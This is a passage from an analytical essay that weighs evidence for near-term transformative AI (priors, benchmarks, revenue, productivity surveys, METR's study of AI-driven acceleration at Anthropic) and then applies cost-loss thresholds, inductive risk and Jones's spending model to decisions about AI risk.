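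The weak point is N, which nobody can observe. The answer is about 8% if N is 100 and 1.4% if N is 1,000. Davidson's approach narrows the dispute but still requires a judgement about N.

He also questioned whether years are the right thing to count. One year of AI research in the 2020s involves far more people and computing power than one year in the 1960s, so it should count as more than one attempt. If, for illustration, the next 15 years contain as much research as the previous 65, then m is 65 instead of 15, and if N stays at 300 the chance rises to 65/429, or 15%. Counting computing power has a similar effect, because developers' use of it has grown fast.

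Combining these measures, Davidson arrived at a best guess of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1–18%, as Karnofsky reports. His best guesses for 2060 and 2100 were 13% and 20%. To get from these priors to Karnofsky's forecasts, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for 10% by 2036, nearly 7 for 50% by 2060, and 8 for two thirds by 2100. Those are ordinary amounts of evidence, so the forecasts aren't extraordinary claims on Davidson's priors.

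These priors are for AGI, so the prior for transformative AI by the same date should be somewhat lower. Five more years without AGI since 2021 have hardly changed the estimate. With N = 300 and n = 70, the chance of AGI in the next 15 years is still about 4%.

### The objections from hype and from steady growth

Some people would lower the prior because experts have been promising human-level AI since the 1950s and all the earlier promises failed.

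Karnofsky relies on a review of past forecasts by Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, who concluded that the history is less embarrassing than people think. The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people have exaggerated how extreme it was. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. So there was only one period of over-optimism about human-level AI.

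If excited people predict AGI whether or not it is near, their excitement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the excitement of some technologists today should not raise our credence. But past failed forecasts are not a reason to go below Davidson's prior, which already includes the fact that nobody has built AGI. Lowering it again because people wrongly expected AGI in 1970 largely counts the same failure twice.

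Economic growth provides a better objection to the forecasts. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years. Karnofsky thinks the AI he has in mind could push growth to 100% a year or more, doubling the economy every year instead of roughly every 25 years. The world has never changed that fast. A sceptic would also expect growth to be speeding up already if AI were about to do this, but in 2021 it was stagnating in the most developed economies.

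Karnofsky replies that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years. A larger population had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could pay for more AI workers, which could come up with more ideas. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy extended the long-run trend and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Davidson, in a separate report on growth above 30% a year, concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

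Roodman's curve is weak support for any date. The economy has not followed it for about two centuries, so using it means treating the whole modern period as an interruption, and Karnofsky warns against relying on it too much. But the reply does show that growth has been steady only in one period, under conditions that AI might change. Karnofsky concedes that the objection makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. That seems right, because so large a change would need some time to work through the economy. The objection is weaker against forecasts of transformative AI by 2060.

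Karnofsky points out that all of these reviews came from the organisation he helped to run. His four answers to the sceptic are therefore less independent than they look, though this doesn't make the reviews wrong.

### Benchmark scores and task lengths

Most people who have raised their credence in these forecasts since 2021 did so because AI systems kept doing better on tests. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of 37 such tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch sees a new, faster trend in this index from early 2024. Todd wrote this before METR's study of Anthropic.

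A rising trend in scores is weaker evidence for early forecasts of transformative AI than it seems, because scores would also rise if transformative AI took until 2080. Suppose the chance of rapid progress by now was 95% if transformative AI is coming within 15 years, and 50% if it isn't. Seeing rapid progress then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in favour of the early forecasts. Seeing none would have given a ratio of 0.1, which would have been strong evidence against them. Many slower forecasts are also consistent with the progress so far.

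A sudden jump could tell us more, because it might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which probably includes more tests of programming and of long tasks that a model does by itself. On this version, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in only two. Todd lists four possible explanations:

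1. It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
2. Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it, which it can't keep doing. (Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggests a much larger model.)
3. Models are learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster progress should continue.
4. AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

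Todd found the first two most plausible. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal tests, which would raise their scores on the AECI more than on outside tests. Only the last of Todd's explanations implies that AI was already driving the progress.

METR's time horizon is easier to relate to real work. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly before Mythos, could complete 14-hour tasks half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 1 hour. This gap matters because an employer would be unlikely to delegate two-day jobs to someone who fails at half of them.

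Todd estimated that Mythos had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 40 hours. The longest task in the test took a person 30 hours, so nobody could check this directly. Some people expect this time horizon to grow faster and faster, because a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on Todd's post objects that people don't work like that, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a large project for a year.

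Naam criticises the time horizon more directly, arguing that the test favours what AI is good at. To score thousands of attempts, testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than most work. In the OpenAI records he relies on, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, and the gap was widening.

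Four months is a short period, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures. His evidence could also partly reflect which tasks staff choose to delegate. But it concerns the work AI would have to do to transform the economy, so it deserves more weight than another record score on a benchmark of well-defined tasks.

### Revenue, chip prices and jobs

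Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is harder to make thousands of companies pay for something useless than to train a model to do well on a test. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. These figures exclude Google's Gemini, whose revenue he could not separate from the rest of Google's.

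This apparent acceleration may have occurred without either company's growth rate rising. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the average moved towards Anthropic's rate as its share of the total increased. If Anthropic was mainly taking customers from OpenAI, its growth would slow once few were left. In the first three months of 2026 it grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold, which Todd thinks it could not sustain because there are not enough chips to serve so many customers.

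Revenue also measures spending, which can overstate or understate the value of AI. Companies may be paying for experiments they will drop, or for tools that staff like but that do not raise output much. But competition may keep prices well below what AI is worth to its users.

The rental price of AI chips is another sign of demand. It used to fall by about 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The rise may have come from a temporary shortage after new programming tools became popular. He reasons that if AI could replace an office worker, companies would bid up the price of the chip it runs on towards the worker's wage. An H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour, while he puts the typical American white-collar wage at about $50. He also estimates that one chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the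 price was still a tiny fraction of what it would be if AI workers were fully equivalent to people.

Employment is the measure closest to the definition of transformative AI, but it responds slowly and is hard to interpret. If companies hire fewer young programmers, the cause may be AI doing the work, higher interest rates, or overhiring a few years earlier. It is more informative to compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't, in the same companies at the same time. Steady employment is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI is useless, that companies are using it to produce more with the same staff, or that they have not reorganised yet.

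So revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful. It is much weaker evidence that AI will soon do most of their work.

### Speed-ups reported inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect would probably appear first inside AI companies, where outsiders have the most trouble checking for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer at the company was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

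Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much counting lines of code overstates the gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, researchers more than doubled their output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. A sceptic would first question his assumption about quality, because AI can write ten lines where a good programmer would write three.

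In a survey by METR (2026), AI users' median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4–2 and their speed by a factor of 3. On one form of the question, they recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

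In a randomised trial, experienced software developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer tools do seem to speed developers up. But the trial had stopped working properly, because some developers no longer wanted to take part or submit certain tasks. They were probably leaving out work where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger than the data showed. Such trials are the best way to measure AI's usefulness, but this one became less reliable as the tools improved.

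Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains than the respondents to METR's survey, with an average of 4 times for Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having all its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood thinks that very unlikely. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

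| What people measured | Reported gain | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day, 2026 against 2021–2024 (Anthropic) | 8x | More code may be worse or wordier code |
| Researcher output inferred from that code (Kwa) | More than 2x | Assumes that quality stayed the same |
| Value of AI users' work (METR's survey) | 1.4–2x | People overestimate how much AI helps them |
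| Anthropic staff's productivity with Mythos (Todd) | 4x | Informal survey; frequent AI users more likely to answer |
| The same gain as estimated by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (Todd) | About 1.6x | One outsider's judgement |

None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments, and AI does not create more of that. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. By Anthropic's own estimate, even a fourfold gain would less than double the speed of progress.

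### METR's study of Anthropic

Surveys and code counts can't settle whether AI is speeding up AI development, so METR looked at the models themselves. On 5 November 2026 it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside examination of the question so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and internal forecasts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

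METR's main measurement compares how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models raised the estimate. The document Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models.

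The confidence interval covers random error in the data but not every choice METR made in analysing them. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it was 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

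METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but its growth had not sped up. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

That 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all current progress. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for about 40% of it, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. AI was mostly helping human researchers. METR's understanding was that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

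The result applies to well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain are tasks that a program or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" ones, which are harder to define. So METR's finding and Naam's can both be true. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast at tasks with clear answers while AI still struggles with much ordinary office work.

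METR saw no major bottleneck, whether in algorithms, data or computing power, that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. It also said the true acceleration could be smaller than the main estimate if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or larger if AI soon takes over more of the research.

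Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show competitors how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

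His reason may be good, but the redactions still weaken the evidence for everyone else. Suppose a real doubling has a 50% chance of happening if transformative AI is near and a 5% chance if it is not. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 90% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The chance of such a report is then 55% if transformative AI is near and 23.5% if it is not. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, compared with 10 for the doubling itself. Readers might be able to lower the 20% considerably if they could examine the data, but they can't, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

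One reason to trust METR's study is that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Zvi notes. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Another reason is that METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

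The most interesting criticism is that AI assistants may not have caused Anthropic's speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread of comments that began in 2024, points out that the ECI trend for the best models had already doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem before answering. Each company's speed doubled once, OpenAI's at that time and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's doubling, since they were not good enough in 2024. So perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of the same training method a year later.

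This explanation fits the public data well and also fits METR's lower figure for all developers. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. However, METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which may have persuaded it that AI was the main cause by October. Future models should help decide between the two explanations. If the cause was a better training method, progress should speed up once and then continue at a roughly steady pace, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, progress should keep getting faster.

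Another critic, dprkay, redrew METR's graph in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less than in METR's version. With so few models, the data can't rule out either version.

Some commentators also called it contradictory for Anthropic to speed up AI development while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. That bears on whether people should trust the company, but not on whether METR's number is right. (Whether the speed-up crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds is a separate matter, though METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had done so.)

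METR's study is strong evidence that AI can speed up AI research, at least in one company and on tasks with clear answers. This is an early step in forecasts of transformative AI. The study is much weaker evidence about whether AI will be able to do most paid work, or whether employers and governments will let it.

### A worked update

Davidson's simplest prior, a 4% chance of success within 15 years, can serve as a rough starting point for transformative AI. That is odds of 1 to 24. If all the evidence together has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 3 to 24, or an 11% chance. If the ratio is 10, they become 10 to 24, or 29%.

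| Prior | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 99 |
| 4% | 11% | 29% | 24 |
| 8% | 21% | 47% | 11.5 |
| 18% | 40% | 69% | 4.6 |

The priors of 1%, 8% and 18% are Davidson's low, middle and high figures for AGI by 2036. Two people who agree that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 can still end up at 9% and 69%, if one starts from the low prior and the other from the high one.

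The ratio depends on how surprising today's evidence would be if transformative AI were not coming within 15 years. Someone might think that AI had a 60% chance of looking as impressive as it does now if transformative AI is coming in that time, and a 20% chance if it is not. That gives a ratio of 3. To get 10, they would have to lower the 20% to 6%, and so believe that better training methods, tidy benchmarks and a temporary burst of spending are together very unlikely to explain what we see. On the evidence above, a ratio of 3 is easier to defend than 10, and anything near 100 is very hard to defend.

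The same calculation should include evidence against the claim. If Naam's data are half as likely when transformative AI is near as when it is not, their likelihood ratio is 0.5. Multiplying this by a ratio of 3 from all the other evidence gives 1.5, which raises the 4% prior to only 6%.

The commonest way to get a much higher number is to multiply evidence that overlaps. Bayes' rule allows us to multiply the ratios of two pieces of evidence, but the second ratio must take the first piece as already known:

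ratio for E₁ and E₂ together = P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)

If we have already read METR's estimate, a newspaper report of it adds no evidence about whether transformative AI is near. The newspaper was equally likely to repeat the estimate either way, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1.

Most overlaps are partial and harder to notice. Suppose that benchmarks, time horizons, revenue, staff surveys and METR's study would each have a ratio of 3 if it were our only evidence. Multiplying the ratios gives 243, which would raise a probability of 4% to 91%. But these results have common causes. A model that is good at programming gets a better AECI score and a longer time horizon, sells better, and pleases the company's own engineers. Once we know one of these facts, the others are much less surprising. If the ratios were 3, 1.5, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1 after allowing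 for the evidence already counted, they would multiply to about 7, and the 4% would become 23%.

Even experts can miss that two results rest on the same data. Todd compared two apparently separate results for Mythos, one on Epoch's index and one on Anthropic's, and wondered which to trust. A commenter pointed out that Naam had converted Anthropic's data to get the Epoch figure, so there was only one measurement. Todd's estimate of Mythos's time horizon also came from Anthropic's index.

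The prior can also overlap with the evidence. Davidson's 8% already reflects the rapid growth in researchers and computing power, so someone who starts there should not raise it again merely because companies are investing more in AI. Similarly, the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward mainly because of METR's study, so a reader who has already updated on the study should update on the new forecast only to the extent that it reflects other information.

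## How probable the change must be before acting pays

Someone who thinks there is a 10% or 25% chance of transformative AI within 15 years still has to decide what to do about it. How probable the change must be to justify an action depends on the action's downsides and how much harm it would prevent. For most actions this threshold isn't 50%, although many people treat 50% as the natural dividing line and do nothing when the chance is lower because the change "probably won't happen".

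### The break-even probability

Suppose that an event has probability p and would cause a loss L. If nobody prepares, the expected loss is pL. If somebody takes an action that costs C and removes a fraction r of the loss, the expected total is

C + p(1 − r)L

The action pays when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to C < prL, or

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which an action's expected benefit exceeds its cost. The formula also works for an action that makes the event less likely instead of less harmful, if r is the fraction by which the action reduces the probability.

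For the householder by the river, moving her $10,000 car uphill costs $20 of time and protects it completely, so moving it pays if the chance of a flood is above 0.2%. Hiring flood barriers for the winter costs $3,000 and would prevent half of the $40,000 of damage a flood would do to her house, so hiring them pays only if the chance is above 15%. If the chance is 10%, she should move the car but not hire the barriers. There will probably be no flood, but moving the car will still have been the right decision.

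The formula comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists call it the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. The simplest version assumes that the action prevents the whole loss, so the threshold is C/L. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) gives the same rule and cites a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier for the derivation. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later used the model to study what probability forecasts are worth to different users.

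Real thresholds in this field are low. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios of 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for deciding how much fuel to load onto aircraft, and 12.5% for gritting roads. A road authority that grits whenever the chance of ice exceeds 12.5% will often send out its lorries on nights when no ice forms.

False alarms can also make people stop listening to warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, extend the model to include the share of people who comply with a warning. If each false alarm lowers that share, forecasters should wait for a somewhat higher probability before issuing a warning. The same problem would arise for a government that announces an AI emergency every year, but not for one that quietly pays for monitoring.

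Richardson also points out that most people are risk-averse, so they will pay for protection even when the probability is below C/L. This is clearest when the protection is complete. If the action might fail, a cautious person also has to consider the worst outcome, which is paying for the action and suffering the loss anyway.

### One credence and three actions

Suppose AI might cause a loss of 100 units, and each of three measures would prevent 10% of it. Then rL is 10 for each measure, and the thresholds depend only on the costs.

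| Measure (illustrative) | Cost | Break-even probability | Expected net gain at a 30% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with plans to act on the results | 0.1 | 1% | +2.9 |
| Safeguards on new models | 2 | 20% | +1 |
| A halt to development | 8 | 80% | −5 |

A person who thinks the change is 30% likely should support monitoring and safeguards but oppose the halt. These positions are consistent, and she doesn't need to become more certain before supporting the cheaper measures.

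The table also shows that a disagreement about probabilities matters only when it changes which measures people should support. People with credences of 25% and 70% should support the same two measures, so they don't need to agree on the forecast to agree on what to do. Credences of 15% and 25% are much closer together, but people who hold them should disagree about the safeguards.

The halt has a high threshold partly because the table assumes that it removes only 10% of the loss. If every major developer joined, it might remove 40%, and the threshold would fall to 8/40, or 20%. If one country halted alone and removed only 5%, the threshold would be 8/5, or 160%, so the halt would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain. Much of the dispute about a halt is therefore about whether it would work, which better forecasts of AI progress can't settle.

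The formula and the thresholds in the table use the probability of the loss, which is easy to confuse with the probability of transformative AI. If the loss occurs in only one in ten futures with transformative AI, someone who is 30% confident of transformative AI should be only 3% confident of the loss. A 3% probability still justifies the monitoring, but not the safeguards.

### Benefits that an action delays

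A measure's cost, C, includes any benefits that it delays or prevents. If a halt postpones a cancer treatment by a year, C includes the deaths that the treatment would have prevented in that year, as well as the inspectors' salaries. Delaying the treatment adds much less to C than losing it permanently.

Some of these benefits would exist only if transformative AI were really on its way, so this part of the cost rises with the forecast. Let p now be the probability of transformative AI, L the average loss if it comes, c the measure's direct cost, and D the value of the benefits that the measure would delay or prevent if the technology were coming. The measure pays when c + pD is less than prL, and so when

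p > c / (rL − D)

Suppose a measure has a direct cost of 2 and would prevent a loss of 10 if transformative AI arrives. If the measure sacrifices no benefits, the threshold probability is 20%. If it also sacrifices benefits worth 5, the threshold rises to 40%. If it sacrifices benefits worth 10 or more, it is never worth taking, however confident people are that transformative AI is coming. A confident forecast of enormous change is therefore not enough to justify slowing down, because it also raises the expected value of the benefits lost to delay.

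These benefits could be very large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reports a result from his earlier work that if AI would lower death rates, people may be right to accept a fairly large one-time risk of extinction to get it. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary on that earlier work, also considers pausing to work on safety and growing the economy without advanced AI. It finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people would then give up less by waiting.

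### Inductive risk

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

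Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that the philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If Rudner is right, two scientists can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether anyone has "shown" that an AI system is dangerous, because they differ on which mistake would be worse.

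One objection is that scientists should only report probabilities and let other people choose. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) supports this with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence that the batch is safe might be strong enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. The hypothesis that it is safe doesn't specify who will receive it, so the scientist can't know how harmful a mistake would be. Scientific laws have even more uses, and the harm from a mistake is different in each.

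Weather forecasting supports Jeffrey's view. In one of Richardson's examples, a yes-or-no forecast of rain gave some users up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users whose cost-loss ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from it. All users did better with probabilities, because each could apply their own threshold. Thompson estimated in 1972 that better forecasting could save the United States $739 million a year, of which $322 million would come from telling users how uncertain the forecasts were.

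Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 10%. This reply is weak because a scientist can report a rough range, or say how much her estimate might change, without declaring any figure established. John Norton also denies in *Epistemic Virtues* that Rudner's paper establishes the claim in its title.

Heather Douglas gave a better reply in 2000, arguing that scientists make choices that risk error long before they report a result, including when they choose a method and classify their data. One of her examples was research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody has to decide how to count a borderline slide, and the probability that reaches the minister already reflects that decision.

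AI testers also have to judge borderline cases. A model might give a novice mostly correct instructions for making a pathogen but leave out a step. Testers who count this as a dangerous answer will raise more false alarms, while those who don't will miss more real dangers. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up likewise depended on choices METR made in its analysis.

Jeffrey is still right about the final decision. A testing group can't know every way people will use its results, so it should give a probability and let them set the threshold for acting. But it should also say how it handled the borderline cases and how much the probability would have changed if it had handled them differently.

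### Standards of proof

Courts also demand more evidence where mistakes are worse. In an ordinary civil case in Britain or America, the claimant wins if her claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose that convicting an innocent person does harm W, acquitting a guilty one does harm A, and the probability of guilt is p. A conviction does less expected harm than an acquittal when (1 − p)W is less than pA, which means

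p > W / (W + A)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil case. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes W ten times A, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts generally avoid putting a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but most people would expect it to be around this level.

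The police need much less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner, because a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken prison sentence. The law therefore sets different thresholds for different actions, and governments need to do the same for AI.

People sometimes want something like proof beyond reasonable doubt before a government restricts AI. Under the break-even formula, a 91% threshold makes sense only if the restriction costs 91% as much as the harm it would prevent. That might be true of a badly designed halt, but it is very unlikely for a rule that makes companies report their test results.

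The law of negligence is a closer comparison, because it concerns precautions against accidents that have not yet happened. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is the cost-loss rule for a precaution that fully prevents the loss. Under it, the owner can't use the accident's being unlikely as a defence on its own.

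### The coronavirus in February 2020

Scott Alexander applied this kind of reasoning to the COVID-19 pandemic in his Slate Star Codex essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He argued that the pandemic was hard to forecast. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of there being at least 200,000 cases a month later, but there were. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier.

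Alexander instead faults journalists and officials for treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to tell people not to worry. If an expert thought the chance of disaster was 10%, he says, the headline should have been that there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and keep everybody at home for months. But people waited for proof and took comfort from there being only ten cases in the United States. In a response to the essay, UnHerd points out that nobody plays Russian roulette just because there is an 83% chance of surviving.

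Alexander illustrates the difference between a credence and an action with a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in the hope that someone will revive them later. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, gave it a 12% chance of working. A control group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. Credence alone therefore can't explain who signed up. Alexander concludes that the forum users thought a 12% chance of eternal life was worth the price of being frozen, while the others stopped at "probably won't work". But the survey doesn't show that one group reasoned better, because the groups may also have differed in how much money they had or how much they wanted to live for centuries.

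Alexander treats face masks the same way. Health authorities had told people not to wear them, because few good trials showed that they worked. He thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that they did, and wearing a cloth over your face is very little trouble. The uncertainty here was about r, the fraction of the harm that masks would prevent, and waiting for certainty about r makes no more sense than waiting for certainty about p.

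The writer Zeynep Tufekci urged people to prepare for the coronavirus in February 2020. She had also warned about Ebola in 2014, quoting an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she had said that Ebola might become a disaster and that people should prepare, and both could be true even though no disaster followed. His reasoning is fair, but it could also excuse somebody who raises the alarm about everything. To tell the difference, we would have to check many of her warnings to see whether disasters happened often enough to justify what she recommended.

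The essay is weakest on costs. Alexander says quarantine and social distancing would be worthwhile if they had a 10% or 20% chance of averting catastrophe, but he does not estimate what they would cost. A 10% chance that these measures prevent a pandemic is also different from a 10% chance of a pandemic.

Jones provides a figure that makes a rough calculation possible. Early in the pandemic, he and two colleagues estimated that society would be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid-19, assuming that it killed 0.44% of people. A 10% chance of that loss is worth 2.8% of GDP. Measures that removed half of the loss would therefore have paid if they cost less than 1.4% of GDP. Even with a 3% chance, they could have cost up to 0.4%. That would have paid for a great many masks and tests, but it would not have paid for closing most of the economy for months. (The superforecasters'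 3% was for a number of cases, not for a pandemic this deadly, so it is only a stand-in.)

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The break-even formula shows whether a fixed action is worth taking. Jones allows any level of spending, so he must find the point at which another dollar would no longer reduce the risk by a dollar's worth.

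He starts with the value American regulators put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5–10% of income each year to avoid it, provided the spending is effective.

The full model treats society as one person who divides her income between consumption and safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main version. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so the model says nothing about a halt, and the main version gives no weight to future generations. If she spends x on safety, the risk of extinction is

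δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effectively spending removes it. In the main version, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on safety.

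Under the main assumptions in Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk of extinction is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (main value) | Lower value and best spending | Higher value and best spending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% |
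| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (50%) | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger (10) | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

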